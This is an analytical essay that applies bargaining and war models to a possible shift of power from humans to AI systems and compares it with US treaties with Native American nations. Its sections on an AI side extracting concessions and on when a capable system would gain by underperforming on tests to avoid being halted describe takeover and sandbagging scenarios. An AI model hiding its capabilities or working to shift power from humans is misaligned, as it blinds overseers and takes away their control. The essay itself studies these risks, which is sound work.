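Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power because models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems help build their own successors. Goldstein adds that a rapid shift in power is especially dangerous because the declining side has less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an agreement. Evidence published in November 2026 is relevant to all three reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power.

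Goldstein's case for predictable improvement rests on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI released loss figures for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

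The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary causes could explain most of this. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. The fast decline would then reflect delayed progress arriving all at once, and it would slow down again. That would be reassuring about the long-run trend but less so about war, because Powell's condition depends on the size of a jump, not on whether the pace lasts. Two years of progress arriving in a few months would leave little time to agree on new terms.

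The best evidence on self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

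*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the findings as a sign that AI systems could very soon be improving themselves without much human help, and says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts that less than a year away.

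Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects it was the same one-time gain arriving later. Both explanations accept that Anthropic sped up, but they differ on whether the speed-up will cause further acceleration, which would shorten the time humans have to respond, or lead to a faster but steady pace.

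Progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of programming problems that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests developers have not focused their recent training on such problems. War is even less like a well-specified task, although parts of it, such as breaking into a computer network, have a clear test of success.

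As with benchmark scores, nobody knows how to convert these measurements into w. A model could become twice as capable without changing the odds much if it still needed people to keep the electricity on, and the odds could then jump when that last dependence ended. Goldstein's list of sudden shifts that made war more likely includes Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904. Workers had laid the track over many years, but trains could not run the whole way until the last gap was closed. Smooth progress in AI could likewise produce the sudden changes in power that Powell's condition describes.

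### Stopping development instead of fighting

Humans could also try to stop the shift by halting AI development while they still control the chips and data centres. Mohseni treats this choice as a two-period model. After the first period, humans can halt development, which preserves the existing agreement and what each side gets from it. If they let development continue, the two sides reach a new agreement, by which time the AI side is more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. Humans halt if the new agreement would leave them worse off than the old one.

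In the earlier bargaining example, suppose the AI side begins with an independence of 0.3 and little bargaining power, so humans hold 0.55 of the resources. The AI side can produce 1 unit of output per unit of resources, so its 0.45 share gives it an output of 0.45. If development continues, it will be able to produce 10 units per unit of resources, its independence will rise to 0.8, and it will bargain well enough to reduce the human share to 0.14.

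| Outcome | Human share | AI side's output |
|---|---|---|
| Humans halt development | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Development continues, with new terms | 0.14 | 8.6 |
| Development continues, and the AI side keeps a promise of 0.60 | 0.60 | 4 |

Humans would rather halt development than accept a share of 0.14, and if they halted, the AI side would miss nearly all of its possible growth. Both sides would do better if the AI side promised humans 0.6 and kept its word. But once development had gone ahead, the AI side could produce 8 units without human help, twice what it would have left if it kept the promise, and humans could no longer halt. Humans would therefore not believe the promise and would halt development first. Mohseni proves that if the AI side could bind itself in the first period to a share in the second, humans would halt only when no share could have made continuing better for both sides.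 An AI side that cared enough about people would not need to bind itself, because it would choose to leave them enough.

A halt is much more attractive to humans than a war. In Powell's model, humans tolerate a decline until it would leave them worse off than a war, because fighting destroys resources and they might lose. In Mohseni's model, they halt as soon as they expect to be any worse off than they are now, because halting preserves what they have. The option to halt therefore makes early resistance more likely and peaceful erosion less likely. Growth would have the opposite effect, since people might accept a smaller share if it gave them more. By Mohseni's formula for human wellbeing, if resources became five times as productive when humans use them, a share of 0.14 would be worth more to humans than 0.55 is now.

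Mohseni assumes that humans can halt with certainty and as a group, but in practice every leading developer would have to stop. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a less drastic approach in which companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and none crosses a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing his company's own loss figures. He wrote that developers must avoid AI self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit.

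### Why a capable system might hide its strength

To halt AI systems in time, humans have to know how capable the systems are, and experts who have seen the same data can disagree about that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models from July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

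Better knowledge would not necessarily bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Humans who became certain that the AI side would soon overpower them might fight for the same reason. An AI side that expected this would have reason to keep them uncertain.

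Mohseni shows when hiding would pay. Suppose humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, and a system gains V if they let development continue. If it underperforms on purpose, testers catch it with probability η. Hiding is worthwhile if it costs less than:

(1 − η)V

If V is 10 and testers catch three systems in five, a system would give up as much as 4 to hide its abilities. If they catch 19 in 20, it would give up at most 0.5.

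When hiding is easy enough and highly capable systems are not too common, every highly capable system hides its capability. Humans then learn nothing about capability from the tests, just when they need that information to decide whether to halt. Aligned systems also hide if they value continuing, so catching a system hiding would not show that it was misaligned.

Mohseni notes that researchers have already got language models to deliberately underperform in capability tests. METR's *Notes* describe a comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests, in which recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake. This ability would help a system that wanted to hide its strength, but the comparison does not show that any model was trying to.

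Mohseni therefore recommends against basing a decision to halt on capability alone. Pretraining loss may be harder to hide than a test score, because developers can measure it before they train the model to carry out tasks. But a measurement taken that early does not reflect any abilities the later training adds.

The AI side cannot win concessions with strength that it conceals from humans. Suppose humans believe that the odds are even and hold 0.6, while w has in fact risen to 0.8. When the AI side reveals its strength, it can demand at least 0.64, which leaves humans with at most 0.36. Humans might have fought earlier to prevent this, but fighting now would give them only 0.16, so they concede. Successful concealment thus leads to the same loss as gradual erosion, but the loss comes all at once, after the best time to resist has passed.

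Humans who understood this incentive might act before they had proof. Mohseni's result holds only if highly capable systems are fairly rare. If they were more common, humans would stop trusting poor test results and would have reason to halt systems that looked weak, including some that really were.

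## How each concession can weaken the next bargaining position

Concessions can make the AI side stronger. If it gains land, electricity or a chip plant in one settlement, it can use them to build, run or equip more data centres, and so bargain harder in the next. The human share could then keep falling even if chip designs and training methods stopped improving.

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each division sets the odds of winning a war in the next round. Fearon found that a state usually gives up territory a little at a time rather than refusing the first concession, even though it knows others will follow. Whether the losses ever stop depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning.

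### Why humans would accept each small loss

In every period of Fearon's game, one side demands a new division and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Here the AI side makes the demands and humans respond. The winner of a war takes everything for good, and fighting reduces humans' payoff by a one-time amount, c. If humans fight straight after a demand, they face the old odds, because the AI side has not had time to turn its gain into strength. If they accept, they face the new odds from the next period on.

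Suppose humans hold h₀ and the AI side demands that they go down to h₁. Let w₀ and w₁ be its chances of winning at those two divisions. The AI side does best by demanding just enough to leave humans indifferent between fighting and accepting:

(1 − w₀)/(1 − β) − c = h₁ + β × [(1 − w₁)/(1 − β) − c]

The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the value of one period of peace with h₁, followed by the value of fighting in the next period. Humans can expect no more than the value of fighting in that next period, because the next demand will again leave them indifferent between accepting it and fighting.

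Suppose humans begin with a share of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9, and a war would lose them the equivalent of one period's whole prize (c = 1). Holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If each side's chance of winning equals its share, fighting at once is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to humans. If they accept 0.39 instead, they get 0.39 now and a position next period worth 0.39 × 10 − 1 = 2.9, or 2.61 after discounting, for a total of 3, the same as fighting at once.

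Losing 0.01 in every period from now on costs humans 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If a war costs them 1, delaying it by one period saves them 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The AI side can therefore take 0.01 without provoking a war, and by the same calculation it can take another 0.01 in the next period. Whenever each side's chance of winning a war equals the share it holds, each step is c(1 − β)².

By Fearon's formula, humans have nothing left after 40 periods. Under the game's payoffs, they lose everything sooner, because the formula sets the value of the next period at what humans would get by fighting, even when they would do better to surrender. Once they are down to 0.1, fighting is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to them, the same as surrender, so the AI side can demand everything they have left in the 31st period. Discounted back to the start, the shares that humans hold along the way are worth 3, which is what they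 could have expected from fighting, so the AI side gets the whole gain from avoiding a fight.

Humans who see the danger resist harder. If the odds stayed at 60 to 40 regardless of what each side held, the AI side could take 0.1 at once but would then stop, leaving humans with 0.3 permanently. When the odds depend on holdings, the AI side needs ten periods to take 0.1, but it then keeps taking more.

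How fast humans lose their share depends on their patience and on how much damage a war would do to them. If a war did them twice as much damage, the AI side could take 0.02 at a time. The speed at which the AI side converts gains into strength matters little. If conversion took half as long, each period would be half as long and humans would lose about 0.0053 in each, which is nearly the same rate as before.

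### When the losses stop

Odds need not equal holdings. A small country in the mountains may hold off a much larger neighbour, while on open ground a slight advantage in numbers may decide a war. Fearon represents this with a slope, b, the number of percentage points by which a side's odds improve for each percentage point of the resources it gains. If the sides are evenly matched when they hold half each, humans' chance of winning is:

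0.5 × (1 − b) + b × h

If this goes below 0, the chance is 0, and if it goes above 1, the chance is 1. International relations scholars call it defence dominance when the odds respond weakly (b below 1) and offence dominance when they respond strongly (b above 1). The table shows what happens to humans who start with 0.4 in each case, with the same costs and patience as before.

| Slope (b) | Humans' chance of winning at the start | Share after 1 period | After 10 | After 20 | In the end |
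|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.391 | 0.339 | 0.315 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.390 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.390 | 0.279 | 0 | 0 |

With a slope of 0.5, the losses shrink and the human share settles at 0.3. At that share humans have a 40% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 4 − 1 = 3, the same as keeping 0.3 forever. If the AI side pushed them down to 0.2, their chance would fall only to 35%. Fighting would then be worth 2.5, more than the 2 they would get from keeping 0.2, so the AI side would have to give something back. Fearon calls such a division stable.

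With a slope of 1.5, humans have nothing left after 15 periods, or 18 by Fearon's formula. Fighting and peace are worth the same to humans when their share is 0.7, but this division is unstable. Just below it, each loss reduces the value of fighting more than it reduces the value of peace, so the next loss is larger.

Humans lose about 0.01 in the first concession in all three cases, so they could not tell from its size whether they were heading for a lasting settlement or for losing everything. To tell, they would need to know how resources translate into odds, which nobody has measured for humans and AI systems.

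Humans hold nearly everything today, however, not a share of 0.4. The side that is ahead wins when the odds respond strongly. In the third case, any human starting share above 0.7 ends with humans holding 0.9 and the AI side 0.1, even though the AI side makes all the demands. A strong response would therefore protect humans now, but it would ruin them if their share ever fell below the tipping point.

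That protection assumes that both sides are equally good at turning resources into power, though Fearon notes that the model can drop this assumption. If the AI side's odds were more than 10 percentage points better at every division, the tipping point would disappear and humans would lose everything from any starting share. With the weak response, a 10-point advantage would lower the final human share from 0.3 to 0.1. Technical progress that humans never agreed to could therefore turn a safe position into a losing one.

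### Whether the bargaining procedure matters

All these results assume that the AI side can make take-it-or-leave-it demands. Fearon also asks what must happen under any bargaining procedure in which both sides can choose to fight in every period. The answer depends on whether either side is dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the present division forever.

When each side's odds of winning a war equal its present share, neither side is ever dissatisfied, because fighting would leave it, on average, with that share minus the cost of war. Humans then lose everything only because the AI side makes the demands. If humans made them, the AI side's share would dwindle instead.

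With a slope of 1.5, and if the AI side also loses 1 by going to war, both sides would accept any human share from 0.3 to 0.7 rather than fight. Humans who start at 0.4 are in that range, so a different bargaining procedure might save them. Fearon conjectures that divisions in such a range would last if every change needed both sides' consent. But if the human share fell somewhat below 0.3, the AI side would rather fight than stop there. No procedure could then keep the peace without further human losses, at least if the division could only move in one direction. A human veto over changes would therefore be most valuable while humans still held a large share.

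Fearon's peaceful result assumes that both sides are equally patient. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, found that it can also fail when they are not. If the declining side cares much more about the future than the rising side does, it needs a large payment now to make up for being weaker later, and the rising side will not give up that much. War can follow if concessions change the odds of winning enough. An impatient AI side could therefore be dangerous to patient humans even if both sides agreed on the odds.

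### When one gain brings a jump in power

So far, small losses have changed the odds only slightly. But a river or a mountain pass can give whoever controls it a sudden advantage, and Fearon cites the Golan Heights as an example. Chadefaux adds a state's first nuclear weapon. For an AI side, the equivalent might be the last chip plant that humans could still shut down.

Fearon showed that patient humans would fight rather than yield a prize that makes the AI side's odds of winning a war jump, provided the AI side would rather fight than do without it. If the AI side would not fight for it, the division stays as it is. Even a small jump in the odds can lead to war, because the one-time losses from a war hardly matter to people who care about the distant future.

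Powell objected to that last step. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction of the resources, patience does not remove the cost. Depending on who has the bargaining power, it may then take a large jump to cause a war.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side holds half, and the AI side has a 65% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the original resources to the AI side, so it wants more than the half it has. Suppose also that any further gain would raise its chance of winning to 70%.

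If the AI side makes the demands, it will later leave humans only what fighting is then worth to them, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Fighting now is worth 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, so patient humans fight. They would do so for any jump, however small, because peace gives them no more than fighting would.

If humans make the offers, they need to give the AI side only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 after the jump, and they keep 0.44. They would choose war only if the jump raised the AI side's chance of winning above 90%. That is a rise of more than d/(1 − d), or 0.25, which is also the threshold when the shift in power comes from outside the bargain. Powell's main text presents this threshold as the general correction to Fearon, but the appendix shows that it applies only when the side with the bargaining power is the one that must make the concession. An AI side strong enough to dictate terms would therefore face resistance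 over smaller jumps than one that had to wait for human offers.

Concessions that can't be divided into small steps have a similar effect. For example, a legislature might have to choose between letting AI systems own property and forbidding it. Fearon found that sufficiently patient parties refuse to make even the smallest concession available, so the result is either war or a division that never changes. AI systems that understood this would ask for something easier to divide, such as the right to own one company for one year.

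### Which human holdings would strengthen the AI side

Chadefaux separates things that a party enjoys from things that help it win a war. His model predicts peace even when power is about to shift, as long as states can bargain directly over the things that help win wars, because the rising state can give up some of its future strength in advance. Five powers limited their fleets in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The 1951 treaty that set up the European Coal and Steel Community put two industries essential to war under a common authority, which let Germany's economy grow without alarming France.

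Electricity and computing hardware are hard to sort in this way, because an AI side would use them to pursue its goals and also to prepare for conflict. The importance of land depends more on what the AI side could build there. A desert with good sunlight and a fibre connection could add to the AI side's strength, while a mountain forest of similar size might add almost nothing. Humans who had to give up land would do better to choose areas where the AI side could build little of use, even if they would miss those areas more.

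Conceding a chip plant to the AI side increases what that side can produce. If the plant runs without human workers, it also raises the AI side's independence (θ), so humans have less to withhold. The same is true of mines, power stations and repair workshops. Conceding chips would be safer than conceding the plant that makes them, since humans could still stop deliveries.

Legal rights vary even more. Giving an AI system the right to have its stored files preserved would add little to its power if humans still controlled the storage. A right to own property would let it save, invest and buy the other things on the list. Voting rights would add even more power, because whoever controls a legislature can change the rules for energy, land and ownership at once. They are also harder to take back, since the new voters would have a say in the decision.

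Chadefaux admits that parties cannot easily hand over knowledge or experience, which would make up much of an AI side's strength. But he thinks such assets mostly multiply the effect of material ones, so limits on material assets can still work. For example, if power depended equally on hardware and software quality, in the form √(hardware × software), cutting hardware to a quarter would cancel out a fourfold improvement in software. An AI side that needed the hardware for its own goals would have to sacrifice a great deal to keep a promise to make such cuts.

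### Losing influence without any threat

Humans might also give up these holdings without anyone demanding them. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term *gradual disempowerment* for this in 2025. In Jedlička's summary of their argument (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI systems would replace human workers and then human decision-makers in the economy. They would produce more and more of the culture people consume, and states would come to depend on them for administration. Each change would make the next one easier, until institutions no longer served human interests.

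People's economic and political influence could fall together because each supports the other. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to listen. A government that drew its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to protect people's incomes, and poorer citizens would have less power to influence it. In the terms of Fearon's model, votes and wages are part of the prize being bargained over and also a source of bargaining power.

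In Fearon's account, humans act together and yield only because they fear a war. But they might also yield because they are competing with one another. Suppose two rival companies each control 0.2 of the resources and the AI side controls the other 0.6. One company hands control of 0.03 to its AI systems and, because it now works faster, takes 0.05 from its rival. Its share rises from 0.2 to 0.22, but the two companies' combined share falls from 0.4 to 0.37. The rival then has reason to do the same.

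*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, doubts that all humans would lose power. Like Barnett and colleagues, it suggests that capital income and taxes could replace wages, and it adds that AI systems could invest the capital for its owners. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems. The post expects power to become concentrated in a few people. It guesses that everyone losing power, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

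Most of this reply depends on AI systems doing what their owners want. The post acknowledges this and grants that the argument for disempowerment becomes much stronger if they don't. The bargaining models describe an AI side with its own goals, which might manage people's investments for its own benefit. Even honest management would leave people more exposed than they are now, because a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect them.

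Formal ownership can also outlast control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. The comparison has limits, because English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and Parliament's supporters drove out James II. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones, which is closer to bargaining under threat than to losing power gradually without noticing.

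The post also argues that a slow loss would leave people time to notice and respond. Jedlička similarly objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, and that they leave out collective resistance. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. People who expected AI systems to displace them might likewise cause a political upheaval well before the systems were able to displace them. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 show that some resistance already exists.

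Resistance does not guarantee that the losses will stop, though. Humans in Fearon's model see every move, judge the odds correctly and are always ready to fight, yet they still lose everything in two of the three cases above. Their readiness to fight limits how much they lose at a time. The losses stop only if humans remain dangerous when they hold little, or stop conceding things that make the other side stronger. Jedlička identifies ways societies might push back but does not estimate how strong that resistance would be.

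### Whether a small remnant would be too costly to seize

In Fearon's model, a weak side can always keep something if it is the one making the demands. However weak it becomes, it can demand an amount so small that its opponent would rather accept the demand than fight a war. Fearon cites a study of how wars end, in which the losers often kept some bargaining power even after their armies had been destroyed.

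The side that responds to demands has no such guarantee. When humans are weak enough, the AI side can make them choose between a war they would almost certainly lose and giving up what they have left. The harm they would suffer in a war then weakens their position, because it gives them a reason to surrender without fighting. Even if war would harm both sides equally, the prospect of that harm protects only the side that can act first and leave the other to decide whether to use force.

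Suppose people live in a valley that the AI side can take only by attacking, and that it would lose the equivalent of one period's whole prize by doing so. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding the whole prize for ever is worth 10 to the AI side, so certain victory is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Leaving people a tenth of the resources for ever is also worth 9, so the valley is safe if it contains less than a tenth. If the AI side would lose only 0.01 by attacking, the valley would be safe only if it contained less than a thousandth. Now suppose the AI side already holds land from which it can divert the valley's river. It no longer has to attack, and the people in the valley have to choose between starting a war and leaving.

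Real states sometimes fight rather than concede, even against very poor odds, as Poland did against Germany and Finland did against the Soviet Union in 1939. Fearon suggests that such states may hope for outside help, want a reputation for resisting, or have leaders whose interests differ from those of their citizens. Humans facing a united AI side might have no outside help, but an AI side that expected them to fight anyway would have reason to demand less.

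The final surrender in the model also assumes that humans would lose something in a war that they could keep by yielding. People who would die without their last farmland have little to gain by giving it up peacefully, so c would be close to zero for them. When odds equal holdings, each step the AI side can take is proportional to c, so it could take nothing more if c were zero. When the odds respond strongly to holdings, humans keep losing ground even if c is zero. With a slope of 1.5, humans who held 0.4 would drop to about 0.397 in the first period and lose more in each later period. Humans might therefore keep about what they need to survive, but only if the odds did not respond strongly to holdings and humans could still do real damage once they were that poor.

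## What treaties with Native American nations show

The bargaining models predict that a weaker side will accept worse terms as its power declines. Treaties between the United States and Native American nations are among the best records for testing this prediction. The United States made almost 600 treaties and agreements with these nations between 1784 and 1911, often several with the same nation, while the balance of power shifted heavily towards the United States.

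In the 1780s the United States had little money and no real army, and it feared an invasion from British Canada. Native leaders used this weakness by bargaining with Britain and Spain as well as with the Americans, and by 1786 several nations had formed an alliance, the United Indian Nations, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*. In 1791 an alliance in the Ohio country killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote in 1792 that a war over a few settlers' plots would cost other taxpayers a thousand times what the plots were worth. He thought using force against the intruding settlers would be cheaper.

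### Harsher terms from the 1820s

In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, the political scientist Arthur Spirling describes how he measured the change in treaty terms. He converted the treaties into machine-readable text, then calculated how similar they were to one another. The study, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), found that the treaties differed mainly along a single dimension, which ran from mild to harsh terms for giving up land and resources. Spirling used well-known historical examples to help place the treaties on this scale, and checked the results against the treaties' wording.

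Terms became much harsher in the 1820s. By then the United States was richer and stronger, and Britain had stopped backing its Native allies after the War of 1812.

Spirling also tested a rival explanation, that terms depended on who did the negotiating. In 1871 Congress ended the president's power to make treaties with Native nations, which gave the House of Representatives more say over later agreements. If the negotiating body mattered much, terms should have changed then, but Spirling found little sign that they did. He concluded that relative economic and military power drove the terms, and that particular institutions make little difference when one side is overwhelmingly stronger.

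The 1871 reform supports only a narrow conclusion about institutions. It moved authority from one part of the American government to another and gave Native nations neither a veto nor an independent judge, so it does not test whether a rule that bound both sides would have helped. The scale also measures only what the documents required, so a mild treaty that the United States broke would still count as mild.

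### Why purchase gave way to war

Even a much weaker side can settle instead of fighting, so worse terms do not explain why settlers and Native nations fought more often. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked when settlers would buy land and when they would take it.

The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* describes how each side first decided whether to press its claim to a piece of land or give it up. If both pressed their claims, they could negotiate or fight, depending on which was less burdensome. Better weapons made fighting easier, while clear land rights that neighbouring nations recognised made negotiating easier.

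Who pays for the fighting also matters. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers, and they are certain to win a fight for it that would cost them 40. They would pay up to 40 to avoid the fight. If national taxpayers cover 35 of the cost, the settlers would pay no more than 5. Holding a council and getting a treaty through the Senate might cost more than that, in which case the settlers would want the army to take the land, even though the fight would still cost the country as a whole 40.

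The historical pattern broadly fits. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the research, dates the end of the mostly peaceful period to about 1830. At first, settlers had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias. The United States built up a standing army during its war with Mexico in the 1840s and kept a larger one after the Civil War, when battles with Native nations were most frequent.

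According to a review from the Independent Institute, Anderson goes further in a later book and argues that a standing army needed someone to fight. Officers' careers and budgets depended on war. But the army grew at the same time as the settler population, the railways and the demand for gold, so the timing alone cannot show how much each contributed.

Anderson and McChesney also point to land rights, which were clearer among the farming nations of the East than among the Plains nations that followed the bison. But clear rights did not protect the Cherokee. They farmed their land in Georgia and had a written constitution, yet the army forced them west in 1838 and thousands died. Federal officials had signed a treaty with a minority faction of the Cherokee three years earlier, so anyone who simply counted treaties and battles would record the removal as a trade.

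Military strength could affect the price of land even when nobody fought. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis that Anderson supervised, Wood (1992) found that American military strength lowered the price the government paid for Native land, as the bargaining models predict.

### What weakened Native bargaining power

The non-Native population of the United States grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Many of the newcomers could not afford to buy land from the government. In 1820 they had to buy at least 80 acres and pay at least $1.25 an acre in cash. The minimum of $100 was 100 days' pay for a farm worker in Massachusetts, so many people occupied land without permission.

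In 1807 Congress authorised the army to remove these squatters, but the army rarely did. The squatters gained votes as their numbers grew, and from 1830 Congress passed laws that let them buy the land they had occupied. The government had earlier found it cheaper to restrain settlers, but these laws rewarded them for occupying land illegally.

Between 1790 and 1871, Native nations were more likely to give up land in a county if even a few settlers had moved into a neighbouring one, regardless of how many settlers lived in the county itself. Treaty terms worsened for the nations over the same period on Spirling's scale, even though greater demand could have raised the price of their land. This suggests that their loss of power outweighed the land's rising value.

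Native nations also lost the chance to make buyers compete for their land. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court ruled that Native nations could not pass title to private buyers. This left the federal government as the only lawful buyer, so it did not have to outbid anyone. The rule did have some benefits for Native nations. In 1764, leaders of 24 nations had agreed with Britain to allow only sales between governments, partly because private deals caused disputes over who owned the land and whose laws applied there.

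Railways increased the pressure on Native nations. When Congress chartered a railway to the Pacific in 1862, it promised to end Native title along the route as fast as possible. It also gave the company land beside the track, which brought settlers into the middle of Native territory.

Native nations did better where fewer people wanted their land. American officials urged Native people in Michigan to move west in the 1830s, but only 651 of about 8,000 went. Some who stayed bought land at public sales with money they had saved from earlier treaty payments. Michigan's climate and soil made it less attractive to farmers than Georgia, so the government gained less by insisting that they leave.

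In California, by contrast, more than 100 nations signed 18 treaties in 1851. They gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million. California's senators opposed the treaties because some of the land set aside contained gold, and one of them, John Weller, said the whole US Army could not keep miners out. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation.

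A party to a bargain can therefore fail to keep its promises even if its negotiators are sincere, and AI systems might do the same if they are divided.

### From Fort Laramie to the Black Hills

The Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, were an expanding power in the mid-nineteenth century. They had taken land from the Crow and the Kiowa, and the Crow later helped the US Army fight the Lakota. In September 1851 the Lakota, the Crow and several other nations met US officials near Fort Laramie, in present-day Wyoming.

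The officials wanted safe passage for migrants heading west. The nations agreed to keep the peace and to let the government build roads and military posts. In return the government recognised their boundaries, promised to protect them and offered $50,000 a year for 50 years. Bernholz and Pytlik Zillig, who reconstructed the treaty's final text, report that the Senate then cut the payments from 50 years to 10, with up to five more if the president agreed. This reduced the total from $2.5 million to between $500,000 and $750,000. The last of the nations accepted the change in 1854.

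*The Diminishment of the Great Sioux Reservation* (Neville and Anderson, 2013) puts the Sioux territory under this treaty at about 60 million acres. In the 1860s the army built forts across Lakota hunting grounds to protect the Bozeman Trail, a route to the Montana goldfields. Red Cloud, a Lakota leader, organised a war to close the trail. In December 1866 about a thousand fighters lured 80 soldiers over a ridge and killed them all. According to Teaching American History's *Fort Laramie Treaty*, this and other defeats forced the United States to seek peace.

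The transcript in the National Archives' *Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868)* shows how much the Sioux won. The government agreed to close the road and abandon the forts. It set aside a reservation that covered about half of present-day South Dakota, including the Black Hills, and recognised more land to the west as Native territory that no white person could enter without consent. Three-quarters of the adult men would have to sign any later sale of reservation land.

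Red Cloud did not sign until the army had left the forts. This avoided part of the commitment problem, because the government had to act before he gave anything in return. The government's other promises depended on what it would do later. The Sioux could hunt outside the reservation only while there were enough buffalo "to justify the chase", and they agreed to stop opposing the railways then under construction. Those railways brought in hunters who destroyed the herds, so this concession weakened the Sioux in the next round of bargaining.

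In 1874 an army expedition led by George Custer found gold in the Black Hills. The Supreme Court's 1980 opinion in the Sioux case describes what happened next. The army at first tried to keep miners out. In 1875 the government offered to buy the hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. The Sioux leaders, who knew about the gold, asked for at least $70 million. A federal commission later put the hills' 1877 market value at $17.1 million, about three times the government's purchase offer and about a quarter of the Sioux price.

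After the talks failed, President Ulysses Grant secretly ordered the army to stop blocking the miners. The government then told Sioux hunters outside the reservation to return by the end of January 1876 or face the army, although winter made the journey impossible. The treaty allowed many of them to be where they were.

In June 1876 the Lakota and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn. Unlike their victories ten years earlier, this one won them no concessions. In 1868 the United States had given up a road that it could replace with a railway, but now it wanted the gold in the Black Hills.

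The army took the weapons and horses of the Sioux who surrendered, which left them dependent on government food. In August 1876 Congress refused to pay for any more food unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. The government no longer had to offer a fair price, because the Sioux could starve if they refused. Officials arrived in September with an agreement already written, and only 10% of the adult men signed it. Congress enacted it anyway in February 1877.

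| Year | Change in Sioux land | Sioux consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | Treaty recognises about 60 million acres | Leaders sign, then the Senate cuts the payments |
| 1868 | Reservation covers about half of present-day South Dakota, with hunting rights beyond it | Red Cloud signs after the army leaves the forts |
| 1877 | Congress takes more than 7 million acres, including the Black Hills | 10% of adult men sign; the treaty requires 75% |
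| 1889 | Congress breaks up the reservation and opens about 9 million more acres to settlers | Officials collect signatures under heavy pressure |

The acreage in the last row comes from North Dakota Studies' *Standing Rock Reservation*, and other estimates are as high as 11 million acres. The consent rule had some effect at that stage. In 1888 the government offered 50 cents an acre, and Lakota leaders including John Grass persuaded most men not to sign. The next year the government offered up to $1.25. A veto could win the Sioux better terms while the government chose to respect it, but not let them keep the land.

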